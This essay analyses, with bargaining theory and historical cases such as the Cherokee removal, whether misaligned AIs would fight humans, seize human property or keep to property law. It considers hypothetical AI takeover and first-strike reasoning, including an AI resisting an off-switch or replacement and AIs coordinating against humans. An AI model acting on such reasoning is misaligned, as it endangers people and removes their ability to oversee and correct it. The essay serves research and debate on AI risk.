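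Fearon derives a general version for an unlimited number of periods, in which the cost of war is incurred only once. The declining side attacks when *δp₂ − p₁* > *c(1 − δ)²*, where *δ* is the value of the next period relative to this one, *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the declining side's cost. With *δ* at 0.9 and the odds above, the left side is 0.291, while the right side is 0.001 for a war that costs humans a tenth of one period's output.

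In Fearon's model, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. Both sides understand each other's intentions, so humans could know exactly what the AIs wanted, including that they preferred peace, and still attack. This makes the problem hard to solve by reassurance. Fearon mentions one remedy, which is for the rising side to give up or limit some of the sources of its new strength.

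The speed of the change also matters. Suppose that the AIs' chance of winning rises from 60 to 99 per cent in nine equal steps of about four percentage points, rather than all at once. In each period the AIs then need to give humans only enough to make waiting a little longer as good for them as fighting now. They can give humans 69 per cent of output in the first period, 60 per cent in the second, and less in each later period. These shares add up to 3.0, the same as humans could expect from war, so peace holds. In this example peace is possible as long as the AIs' chance of winning does not rise by more than about eight points in the first step. But humans receive their last share in the seventh period, and after that they are too weak to demand anything. The AIs might still choose to give them a little more, but the threat of war would not force them to.

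The AIs can also be the side in decline. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's outline suggested that humans might use powerful AIs to make rapid progress on alignment. Misaligned AIs that had an advantage over humans would then expect to lose it soon, and might need to use it fast. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to care about a good reputation or a growing bank balance. If the law lets it earn 5 per cent of one period's output before it disappears, even a 1 per cent chance of winning control of ten periods' output is worth twice as much to it, before subtracting any losses from fighting.

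Barnett at first rejected this scenario because it seemed to assume that misaligned AIs would act as one group. When the other participant pressed him, he agreed that it was a problem, and said he had mainly been answering other, much weaker arguments that AIs would take over violently. He wants institutions flexible enough to adapt to large changes without collapsing. The other participant doubted that humans could make credible promises either. If AIs received property rights but no political role, and within a few years owned more than 95 per cent of all capital, human governments might tax away or seize that capital, and the AIs would know this in advance.

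Fearon describes another commitment problem, which can arise even when the balance of power is stable. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can make a believable promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. More generally, no deal is safe if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined damage to both sides, measured as a share of what's at stake. Suppose an AI would win 80 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 40 per cent of the time if humans first tried to shut it down. If fighting did each side damage worth 10 per cent of the stakes, no division of the stakes would keep both from attacking.

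Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. He notes that European leaders put great weight on attacking first in July 1914, but even they did not reason that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. They had all lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular war starts. Humans may therefore have a reason to strike first and still not do it.

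### Are these problems worse between AIs and humans?

Goldstein, writing without Salib, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that they are. He limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. Strategic models of this sort wouldn't apply to much stronger systems, he says, just as nobody uses game theory to explain why people step on anthills. The paper therefore asks whether humans who still have enough power to get a decent bargain would manage to strike one.

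The first obstacle is disagreement about who would win. In the $100 example, if both people are sure of winning, each will refuse less than $80, so no split can satisfy both. A critic of Barnett gave a version in which AIs put their chance of winning at 99 per cent and humans put theirs at 50 per cent. If fighting would set the AIs back by 1 per cent of the total and humans by 10 per cent, the AIs will insist on at least 98 per cent and humans on at least 40 per cent.

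Barnett answered that humans are irrational, yet most of them are not at war. He saw no reason for war to become more likely if one side became more rational. The critic replied that people have long experience of fighting each other and can judge their chances fairly well, but have no experience of fighting AIs.

Goldstein gives several reasons to side with the critic. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. AIs may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Biological weapons that would devastate humans may do nothing to AIs, and much of the fighting could be over computer networks. This uncertainty need not cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure. But Goldstein thinks AIs and humans may interpret the same evidence differently, and that many people will assume AIs can never be more than obedient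 tools. Someone who assumes this will put humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate.

An AI could try to correct the mistake by showing what it can do. The critic who calculated the price of survival mentions this possibility but notes that a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or give away a military advantage. Fearon describes the same difficulty between states. States have good reasons to exaggerate their strength, so others discount what they say. A state that explained how it planned to win would also make the plan less likely to work.

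Goldstein also expects unusually large and sudden shifts in power. AIs improve as developers spend more on data and computing, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves. He adds that some of the bargains AIs and humans would most want to make would also shift power. Agreeing to let humans keep an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and allowing the AI to improve itself a little would weaken the humans. Fearon's example is strategic territory, such as high ground, which helps whoever gets it to demand more later.

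Humanity's ability to build new AIs is a similar case and an important objection to the hunter-gatherer comparison. A reply to Barnett's outline points out that weak humans still threaten an AI indirectly if they can create rivals with different goals. Hunter-gatherers pose no such threat to a modern state. An AI could remove the threat without killing anybody by asking humans to give up making advanced chips. But if humans agreed, the AI would lose one of its last reasons to bargain with them.

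The paper's remaining argument is about how far a war would escalate. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have focal points that support this expectation, such as coastlines, the difference between soldiers and civilians, and the line between nuclear and other weapons. These work partly because both sides have cities and civilians to lose. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be in human cities.

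Most of Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and clearly separating military AIs from civilian ones. He even considers giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. He also recommends more trade, and property and contract rights for AIs to support it. Limiting growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, because a gradual shift in power allows bargains that a sudden one rules out. It is also the remedy that would most set back a company or country racing to build better AIs.

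A reader of the forum introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that it treats humans and AIs as two united parties. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or some AIs acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. That seems a fair answer to the objection, but it leaves open whether AIs would form such a group. Barnett's optimism depends heavily on his view that they would compete with each other instead.

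### Barnett's own estimates

Barnett accepts that war is possible. In the outline, which he wrote during Joe Biden's presidency, he called the probability of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years "low (maybe 10% chance of happening)", and said that it was "perhaps significantly more likely in the very long-run". One respondent asked whether he meant 50 calendar years or 50 years' worth of change, since the two could differ greatly if AI speeds up research. In a separate exchange about human irrationality, he said he would not dispute that a war between humans and AIs was "merely plausible (say >10% chance), rather than a default outcome". He added that the sides in such a war probably wouldn't divide cleanly into humans and AIs.

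Later, when he was at Mechanize, Barnett put the probability of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 per cent, assuming AI transforms the world this century, according to the critic who calculated the price of survival. This was lower than his earlier estimate, but it covered a narrower event. Barnett also thought it "highly likely" that humans would at some point trade with AIs that did not share their exact values. The critic considers a 5 per cent chance of extinction a strong reason not to hurry.

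These figures do not show that Barnett has become more optimistic, because a takeover need not kill everyone. They also leave out the outcomes that Fearon's theory makes most likely when one side is far stronger, in which humans survive, nobody fights, and the AIs end up with nearly everything. Barnett has said he would not consider it very bad in itself if AIs lawfully came to own almost all the world's wealth. He has not given a probability that humans would keep their property if AIs could take it by threatening them.

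## Would AIs respect the property of humans who produce nothing?

In Barnett's bargaining argument, humans get less as their power to do damage shrinks, so people who can neither work nor fight would get little. Many people conclude that only AIs that cared about humans would leave them anything. *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. One reader replied by defending the survival of property rights as one scenario worth considering, but still took it as obvious that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned.

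Assadi disagrees. He argues that misaligned AIs could leave an idle woman's house alone even if no one could stop them from taking it. They would hold back because of the effect on other AIs, which also own things and would see them take it.

### The fear of being next

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, like the rule that drivers keep to one side of the road. An AI will spend three years building a warehouse if it expects to keep the warehouse in the fourth, and it expects this because other owners have kept theirs. The argument then goes as follows:

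1. AIs build, save and trade because each expects the others to leave its property alone.
2. Some AIs take the property of humans, who own things under the same law and have not broken it.
3. Every other owner now has to guess whom the robbers will turn on next.
4. Owners who fear for their property invest less and work less, so there is less for anyone to buy, including the robbers.
5. AIs that foresee this leave the humans alone.

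Assadi can apply the argument to pure rentiers because none of its steps requires AIs to like people, share their values, fear them or trade with them. Grace's argument about repeated raids mainly concerns AIs that might become victims themselves. In Assadi's version, even an AI that nobody could rob would lose out, because its suppliers and customers would stop investing.

Assadi uses Alaska to isolate this motive. The other states could change the law to seize Alaskans' property, and could win a war if Alaska resisted. He thinks Alaskans are safe partly because other Americans like them, but mostly because a seizure would make everyone's property look unsafe, which would lead to economic disaster.

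Filan doubted that the comparison carries over to AIs. Alaskans own many guns and could inflict serious losses on anyone who tried to conquer them. He also sees himself as in much the same position as an Alaskan, so he can easily imagine being next. An AI that does useful work is not in the same position as a human who does none. Assadi replied that weak groups can often inflict serious losses on those who defeat them, as insurgents do, but he does not base his argument on this.

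If respect for property were a human instinct, AIs might lack it. Assadi responds with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers, who expect a hunter to hand over his kill to the group. They ridicule and shun a skilled hunter who refuses, and have sometimes murdered one. Strong property rights are therefore a feature of large societies, and Assadi infers that they come from the problems those societies face, not from human nature. This is a good reason to think that AIs in a large economy would want something like property. But the hunter-gatherers also show that intelligent agents can organise themselves in other ways, and the argument doesn't establish whom the AIs would count as owners.

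Assadi also refers to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the poem that begins with the Nazis coming for other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that people protect themselves by respecting others' rights. The story is awkward evidence for his argument, though, because Niemöller learned the lesson too late. He did not see a threat to himself when the regime first took away other people's rights, and AIs that made the same mistake would not be deterred from robbing humans.

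### How afraid would the other AIs have to be?

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *G* be what AIs would gain, once, by taking all human property. Let *q* be the probability that other AIs read the robbery as a threat to themselves. If they do, yearly output *y* falls by a fraction *d* for good. At a discount rate of *r*, a permanent loss of *dy* a year is worth *dy/r* today, so restraint pays when

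*G* < *q* × *d* × *y* / *r*.

Suppose that human property is worth 200, the economy produces 100 a year, fear would reduce output by 20 per cent, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The economy would lose 20 a year, which is worth 400 today. Since the AIs would gain 200 by taking the property, leaving it alone is better for them only if *q* is above one half.

| Case | Value today of the lost output | Restraint pays if |
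|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | *q* is above 0.5 |
| Human property is worth 20, not 200 | 400 | *q* is above 0.05 |
| AIs discount the future at 8 per cent | 250 | *q* is above 0.8 |
| Output falls by 5 per cent, not 20 | 100 | never |
| Output recovers fully after ten years | 154 | never |

Whether AIs would respect human property depends heavily on how much humans own. Alaska's property is worth about $1 trillion, in a country that produces roughly $30 trillion a year. With the same 20 per cent fall in output and 5 per cent discount rate, other Americans should not seize it if doing so carries even a 1 per cent chance of causing a general panic. But humans today own nearly everything, so AIs would have far more to gain by robbing them. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone should expect private property to be respected at limitless scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

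The size and length of the fall in output matter just as much. Assadi's main evidence that the fall could be severe is the collapse of the Russian economy under War Communism, the Bolsheviks' early attempt to do without private property. But the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were producing things. Robbing idle humans would not directly disrupt any work, so the whole fall would have to come from AIs fearing that their own property would be taken too.

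The model also assumes that AIs make one decision together. Suppose instead that a single AI earns 1 of the 100 units of yearly output. If it robs some humans and this is certain to frighten everyone else, it loses 0.2 a year, which is worth 4 today. It therefore gains by stealing anything worth more than 4, although the economy loses 400. Concern for the system won't stop an AI with such a small share of output from stealing unless other AIs punish it.

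Filan raised a related worry. Suppose each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to take some human property, and the first theft gives the others less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, a first theft becomes more likely than not once there are 139 AIs. The argument needs many AIs for other reasons, but having more of them makes a first theft more likely. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another, since each has an interest in keeping the system intact.

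If they do, and the collapse would be deep and lasting, the argument depends on *q*, which in turn depends on whether AIs can see a reason why the robbers would stop after robbing humans.

### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan proposed one reason AIs might not respect humans' property. Property rights are valuable because they get productive agents to work, invest and cooperate. If humans produce nothing, AIs could take their property and announce that everyone who still does useful work is safe. A working AI could believe the announcement, since the others would lose its work if they robbed it.

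Assadi replied that a working AI will not always be useful. He imagined an economy with three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. Type A does useful work now, but better AIs will one day replace it, and it will then live on its savings, just like the humans. A rule that lets productive AIs take the property of those who produce nothing is therefore bad for any AI that expects to become obsolete, including today's best AIs if progress continues.

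An AI has a stronger reason to respect the property of those who produce nothing if it expects to be replaced soon itself. Suppose it will have savings of 100 when it becomes obsolete. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing them would cost it 61 in today's terms if that happens in ten years, but only 14 if it happens in forty. The argument is therefore strongest when AI is improving quickly enough that every system expects to be replaced soon. But it fails for a different reason if AI improves so quickly that one system far surpasses all the others.

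AIs might also escape obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while the human brain did not evolve that way. They agreed that a digital emulation of a person would still count as human, and Assadi suggested that one should be about as easy to modify as an AI. His argument does not depend on this, but if true, it would give humans a way back into work.

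An obsolete AI might have another way out, which they did not discuss. An AI that wants paperclips does not need to own anything itself if it can leave its savings to a newer AI that also wants paperclips. If all AIs could do this, they could agree to rob idle owners without putting their own goals at risk. But they would have to build successors that reliably shared their goals, which is the alignment problem that humans face now. AIs that can't solve it have more reason to protect the property of idle owners.

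Eventually there may be AIs that nothing can improve on. Assadi speculated that fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing even if science were finished, so the best AI for one period might not be the best for the next. His more substantial reply was that the best AIs would still need lesser AIs. Filan gave an example in which unbeatable AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, lesser AIs 40 per cent and humans none. If the unbeatable AIs robbed the humans, the lesser AIs might expect to be robbed next and refuse to work for the same wages. The unbeatable AIs could survive this refusal, which Assadi called a general strike, but higher labour costs might make the robbery unprofitable.

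Filan answered that the unbeatable AIs could get rid of the lesser ones too, and fill the seized hardware with copies of themselves. This makes conquest more attractive than it is for humans. Americans who conquered Alaska would get the land, but they could not run more copies of themselves on it. Assadi had two replies:

- **Sabotage.** Computers are easier to wreck than land. AIs that expected an attack could destroy the data centre they ran on and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners might make valuable hardware much harder to break, and the two agreed that this was an open question.
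- **Small jobs.** Nobody wants to use a gigantic model for simple, repetitive work. If the economy always needs small models, an AI that destroyed the existing ones would have to build more.

The reply about small jobs seems right but incomplete, because the new small models need not own anything. AI systems already do much work without wages or savings. If the unbeatable AIs could build workers that did not want property, those workers would have no reason to strike when humans lost theirs. Sabotage protects the AIs running on the hardware better than it protects human investors, because the woman who owns shares in a chip maker has only an entry in a register, which AIs could delete without going near the factory.

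### Property for one superintelligence

Assadi says in his post that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different focal point. He examines three alternatives to the present system, the first of which gives property only to a single superintelligent AI. He does not consider one that limits property to those who are useful.

If there were no other agents to frighten, *q* would be zero, and robbing humans would pay however little they owned. Assadi therefore has to argue that a single AI is unlikely to get so far ahead. He relies largely on his estimate that there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software.

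The estimate starts from measured returns to research effort in several fields. Assadi trusts the figure for computer chess most, which is also the lowest, because it uses a record of changes over time to the code of Stockfish, a chess program. Other figures rely on weak proxies for research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Outside software, returns to research on soybean yields are typically below 1, the threshold for an explosion, while estimates for semiconductors are between 2.5 and 5.

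On this evidence alone the chance would be about even, but Assadi lowers it substantially because chips and data would be limited during an explosion. He says an AI in a closed room can discover new facts about chess but not about geography. He explains why the chance should be lower but does not calculate by how much. An AI could also pull far ahead in other ways, such as by gaining control of most of the world's chips.

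Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. A person who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, so employers can learn something from exam results. AIs' abilities go together too, but in a different pattern. When he wrote, the best systems beat almost all employees of leading technology companies at competitive programming, yet could not fully replace a junior developer. He expects AIs to learn the missing skills eventually. Until then they will have to work with people, and he thinks they will be "stuck with" the property system they inherit.

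*Give AIs a stake in the future* describes a similar future, in which thousands of firms change gradually and no single superintelligence decides whether to turn on humanity. Uneven abilities make a sudden change less likely. But years of working inside companies would not by themselves give AIs a stake in property, because an AI can do a job without owning anything. Assadi's proposal is meant to give them that stake, so this part of his argument is weaker as a prediction of what will happen if nobody adopts it.

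Barnett's case against a single dominant AI starts from how power is distributed elsewhere. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all very unequal, but one holder rarely has more than, say, 80 per cent of the total. Without specific evidence to the contrary, he expects the same of AIs.

One reply to Barnett suggested looking at how power is distributed among biological species, where a single species dominates all the others. The gap between AIs and humans may come to resemble the gap between species more than the gap between companies. But humans are not a single agent, so the comparison mainly supports the fear that AIs as a group will dominate humans, and is weaker evidence that one AI will dominate the rest.

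Barnett also gives reasons why many AIs might not come to act as one. He expects competing projects to train different systems, and developers to adapt each system in different ways. Even exact copies might have different aims, since each might want more for itself. He thinks coordination mostly means communicating and combining efforts efficiently, which gets harder as organisations grow.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat any number of copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI, because the copies do not seriously compete. On this definition, a world with a billion running systems could have only one AI. Barnett's point about copies is very important here, because a million copies that each want a larger bank balance for themselves need property law to settle disputes. Copies that all want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, have much less need for it.

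Finally, Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would notice power becoming concentrated and could respond. A critic pointed out that people noticed the harm from climate change long ago and have still found it hard to stop. Barnett also thinks humans will hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people, which would leave the problem of perfect coordination to our smarter descendants. This doesn't help someone who plans to live on her investments for the rest of a long life. She would still own things when that problem arose, and would have no say in how the AIs dealt with it.

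### Property for the best coordinators

If there are many AIs with different goals, property rights help them cooperate even though they can't fully trust one another. But if they found a better way to cooperate, they might no longer need property rights, which also protect humans, or they might limit these rights to those who can cooperate in the new way.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect mind inspection and jointly built AIs to do this job, and suggest that AIs might redesign themselves to make inspection easier. Humans couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

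Assadi replies that greater rationality does not remove the two main obstacles to bargaining, which are hidden information and the difficulty of making binding promises. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he says, so handing over a copy of one does not prove that it will keep its promises. He finds the jointly built AI, which he calls a treaty bot, the most intriguing idea. But one party might secretly build in a weakness that a less capable party might be unable to find. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do now, but thinks they will still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour.

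Assadi told Filan that merging two minds sounds exciting but has no obvious use. Simulation seemed more useful to both of them. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they committed fraud.

Simulation might weaken Assadi's argument more than merging would. Robbing humans is supposed to frighten other AIs because it is evidence of how the robber will treat them. An AI that could simulate the robber in a thousand deals with other AIs would have much better evidence, and might find that the robber never cheats other AIs. *q* would then be low even though the AIs remained separate and had different goals. The simulation would have to be good enough to fool the robber, which could otherwise behave well until the test was over.

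AIs could leave humans out without perfect coordination, if they coordinate much better than humans do. For comparison, people don't make contracts with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a good deal of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or mending things in places people can't reach. She therefore rejects the usual explanation that ants are too weak and have nothing to offer. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, including a little extra to attract the ants away from foraging.

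We can't hire the ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Even a simple deal, in which they left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. AIs can talk to humans, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace concedes that humans may eventually become less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She shows that great weakness does not by itself rule out trade, but people who produce nothing need protection even when nobody wants to trade with them.

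Assadi argues that the ant comparison shows only that a creature must understand an offer before it can belong to a system of property. Humans meet that standard. He then compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon uses legal and technical arrangements that the man may never understand, but it does not take his stall. Both take part in the same legal system, each at the level it can manage.

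Filan thought AIs might see humans more as we see ants. They could have forms of organisation as far beyond the company as the company is beyond an anthill, and explaining a useful task to a human might take more effort than the help would justify. He said it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every major advance in coordination. Assadi granted that more such advances are likely, but thought each one would probably leave behind some AIs that were still useful. Those AIs would have reason to object if the others started robbing everyone left behind.

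That reply is stronger than the comparison with Amazon. The ice cream seller is safe partly because the police would protect him and Amazon can't overrule them. The comparison shows that unequal parties can share a legal system when someone else enforces it, but AIs with superhuman coordination might enforce the law themselves. Humans would then depend on the AIs that had missed the leap, and on whether those AIs thought humans were in the same position as them.

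### Property for AIs only

AIs could also keep property rights for every AI, however weak or obsolete, and withdraw them only from humans. This is the most difficult alternative for Assadi, because AIs would then have no reason to fear losing their property when they become obsolete, and that fear is supposed to protect people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could follow a rule of respecting one another's property but not humans'. They compare this to a farmer who takes a hen's eggs, which gives his neighbours no reason to stop lending him tools. They add that all AIs would prefer such a rule to going along with a "joint hallucination" that slow primates control almost everything on Earth.

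A defender of Assadi can reply that humans, unlike the hen, would already own property when AIs arrived, and that the AIs would have traded with them under the same law. Taking property from humans who produce nothing could still alarm other owners, just as a village would be alarmed if a farmer took eggs from the kitchen of a neighbour too old to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this reply with another example. They imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey the mice's decisions. The mice are ordinary animals that choose between policies by running across a board. Nobody can say exactly how the arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans would soon hold almost all the real power, because the mice could do nothing to defend their legal title.

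The example is persuasive partly because mice can't understand what they own. They could not hire a lawyer, notice a fraud or sell a building, and their decisions would be nonsense. Humans could at least do these things, or hire an AI to do them. The mice also own most of the city and govern it, so the people would gain a great deal by ignoring the law. If the mice owned one barn, and people could not take it without casting doubt on the title to every other building, the outcome would be much less clear.

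Even so, people would take the barn without worrying about their own houses. People generally respect the ownership of an infant or a very sick person who can't manage his building, but everybody has been an infant and most people expect to be ill, so that rule protects them too. A rule protecting the property of mice wouldn't protect people in this way, because no human will ever be a mouse. Likewise, a rule protecting the property of biological humans wouldn't protect AIs, which will never be biological humans.

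Filan asked about pigs, which seem to understand in some sense that they do not want to die. If the fear of being next worked across species, people might spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs, but they don't. Assadi first answered that animals don't respect such a norm themselves, since pigs sometimes kill people. Filan pointed out that the argument doesn't need this kind of reciprocity, because AIs are supposed to spare humans out of fear of stronger AIs, whatever humans do.

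Assadi then said that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge their conduct, whereas every AI will know that more advanced AIs are coming. This is a real difference, but people who work on the risks from AI have considered this possibility, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat, though they are more often vegetarian than other people. This evidence is informal, and one person's diet has almost no effect on what future AIs will do, but it does not suggest that the fear of being judged by them is strong.

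In his post, Assadi defends human owners by asking why a conflict would divide AIs from humans. He argues that the world can be divided in countless natural ways, and most of these divisions never lead to war. Future conflicts might set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another or, later, some AIs against others. He also thinks that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideologies or from threats that one side feels it has to carry out, and that AIs' culture is not particularly alien at present. He says the moral reasoning of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, seems better to him than any politician's.

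The point about mixed groups is partly right, because AIs that rely on human allies would not want a rule that robbed those allies. But it is much weaker once humans live entirely off what they own, because allies who contribute nothing are not worth much. Wars of extermination are also the wrong comparison for property, since AIs could take everyone's shares without killing anybody. Governments have often taken a minority's property without fighting a war.

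Assadi's other answer is to make the line between AIs and humans less obvious. If the law denied rights to all AIs, they would share a grievance, and the law would mark out the two sides. He points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately. In 1804, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in Haiti. Giving AIs property rights would remove this shared grievance as a source of solidarity, although humans would still be easy to identify.

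Assadi reads the history of conquest, including the destruction of the Tasmanians, as evidence that robbery is most likely when a powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a weaker one. If various kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people, he expects a relationship closer to that between Amazon and the ice cream seller. When Filan asked about other cases, Assadi said that twenty AIs taking off quickly or a single AI pulling ahead slowly would be worse than this, but not as bad as a single AI taking off quickly.

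He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. His main reason for not putting the risk lower is the possibility of a rapid takeoff by one AI or a tightly coordinated group of them, though this estimate is separate from his figure for a software intelligence explosion. The estimate covers only catastrophes, so it excludes a future in which humans live on in peace after AIs have taken their property.

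Gradual development could also help human owners by mixing their property with that of AIs. Suppose that people and AIs both invest in a fund, the fund lends to companies that AIs run, and some of the human investors are trusts, estates or digital emulations of people. Anyone who wanted to cancel only the human claims would first have to decide which claims were human. AIs with money in the doubtful cases could lose it, and lenders would not know which debts were still good. But if the fund's register recorded whether each investor was human, AIs could quickly cancel the human claims and leave their own untouched.

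## What happened to weaker owners when stronger societies reached them?

Both sides of this debate use the history of conquest. Interviewing Assadi in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Filan said that people who worry about AI, notably the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, point to technologically advanced societies that killed people in less advanced ones and took their property. Assadi answered that conquerors seldom took everything and that, when they did, it was usually a mistake. He also thinks that attacks on property in general have ended in economic ruin.

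The same cases also test whether robbing weak owners frightens strong owners. The United States provides the best evidence because it took land from many Indigenous nations and left records of the treaties, court rulings, payments and battles.

### The Cherokees and the Supreme Court

By the late 1820s the Cherokee Nation, whose land lay in Georgia and neighbouring states, had roads, mills, schools, a newspaper and a constitution modelled on that of the United States, according to the history *Cherokee Removal*. People who wanted to move the Cherokees west of the Mississippi claimed there was little evidence of progress. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found from the statistical record that most Cherokee households produced surplus food.

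The Cherokees were therefore nothing like rentiers, and they had changed much as Thomas Jefferson had wanted. Under his plan, as Assadi describes it, tribes that lived by hunting or simple farming would learn modern farming, need far less land, and give up most of the rest. But the Cherokees' success made them look permanent, which made settlers more determined to remove them, especially in Georgia after gold was discovered on Cherokee land in 1829. Trade gives a stronger party a reason to keep its partner only if the trade is worth more than the partner's property.

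The Cherokees also had law on their side. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, explain that the early United States treated Indigenous nations as sovereign. Under an act of 1790, people could validly acquire land from them only through a public treaty with the federal government. The policy was partly prudent, because the government had little money and no standing army, and the nations could fight well or ally with a European power. By 1790 officials had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Jefferson complained that settling a few intruders could start a war and cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes." He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

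The Supreme Court gradually weakened this position. In 1823 it held that Indigenous nations could occupy their land but not sell it to whomever they liked, and in 1831 it called the Cherokees a "domestic dependent nation", neither a state nor a foreign country. But in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

Removal went ahead anyway. President Andrew Jackson supported it, and Congress had already voted money to exchange land in the east for land beyond the Mississippi. In 1835 a group of Cherokees who had agreed to move signed the Treaty of New Echota. The Cherokee Nation protested, and Carlos and her co-authors consider the treaty invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The federal government said it could not protect the Cherokees, and the army then marched those who had stayed to what is now Oklahoma.

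The treaty gave the Cherokees $5 million for about 7.9 million acres, or 63 cents an acre. At the time, the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. The comparison is rough because the government had to survey public land before selling it, while the Cherokees had already cleared and farmed some of theirs. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that the unpaid value of the land was the Cherokees' largest loss, followed by lost farm output. The paper puts the number of deaths considerably below the usual figure of 4,000. But relative to a year's income, removal cost the Cherokees more than any major war has cost Americans.

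American taxpayers lost too, bearing about 44 per cent of the total social costs by Gregg and Wishart's calculation. But taxpayers all over the country shared this cost, while the people who got the farms and the gold were mostly in Georgia. This is the split Jefferson had complained about, and it weakens any argument based on what robbery costs the stronger society as a whole. A small group of AIs might likewise keep what it took from humans and leave other AIs with most of the cost.

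### Why nobody stopped the settlers

Assadi blames the Cherokees' loss of land on Jackson's racism and a shortage of police to keep whites out. He thinks the United States should have policed the intruders, as he hopes AIs would police each other. Filan replies that the United States would have struggled to police Jackson, its own president. Assadi answers that this only reflects a bad political system or voters with bad preferences. He grants that an AI that saw humans as Jackson saw Native Americans would be dangerous even if it had property rights.

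Carlos and her co-authors give a less personal account. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to remove squatters from federal or Indigenous land, but it rarely did. As the settler population grew, squatters gained political power. From 1830 Congress passed a series of temporary acts, and in 1841 a permanent one, that let squatters buy 160 acres at the minimum price when the land came up for auction. These acts gave people who had settled illegally a legal advantage, which encouraged more people to do the same.

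In California, more than 100 Native nations signed treaties in 1851, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator Weller of California said that the reservations contained minerals and that the whole army could not have kept miners out. This may have been an excuse, but the officials who should have enforced the boundary answered to the people crossing it. AIs that policed other AIs could have the same conflict of interest if their security or income depended on the offenders.

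### Did removal make later wars costlier?

Assadi argues that Jackson's policy harmed the United States because tribes further west could no longer trust it. He says they reasonably refused to do business and fought instead, which made the Indian Wars worse. If so, the federal government suffered for breaking its word, much as AIs that robbed humans would supposedly lose the trust of other AIs.

Some of the timing fits. *Raid or Trade?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, summarises work by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found frequent treaties and few battles until about 1830, then a shift towards warfare as the frontier moved west. But according to *The War-Treaty Ratio*, from the magazine Reason, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, a period that includes the Cherokee removal. Battles outnumbered treaties only over the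 next three decades.

*The War-Treaty Ratio* suggests another cause, the standing army that the government created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers who wanted to take land by force had to fight for it themselves or find a local militia to help, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards, they could leave much of the fighting to an army that other people paid for. The dates fit this explanation slightly better, although distrust could also have taken time to spread.

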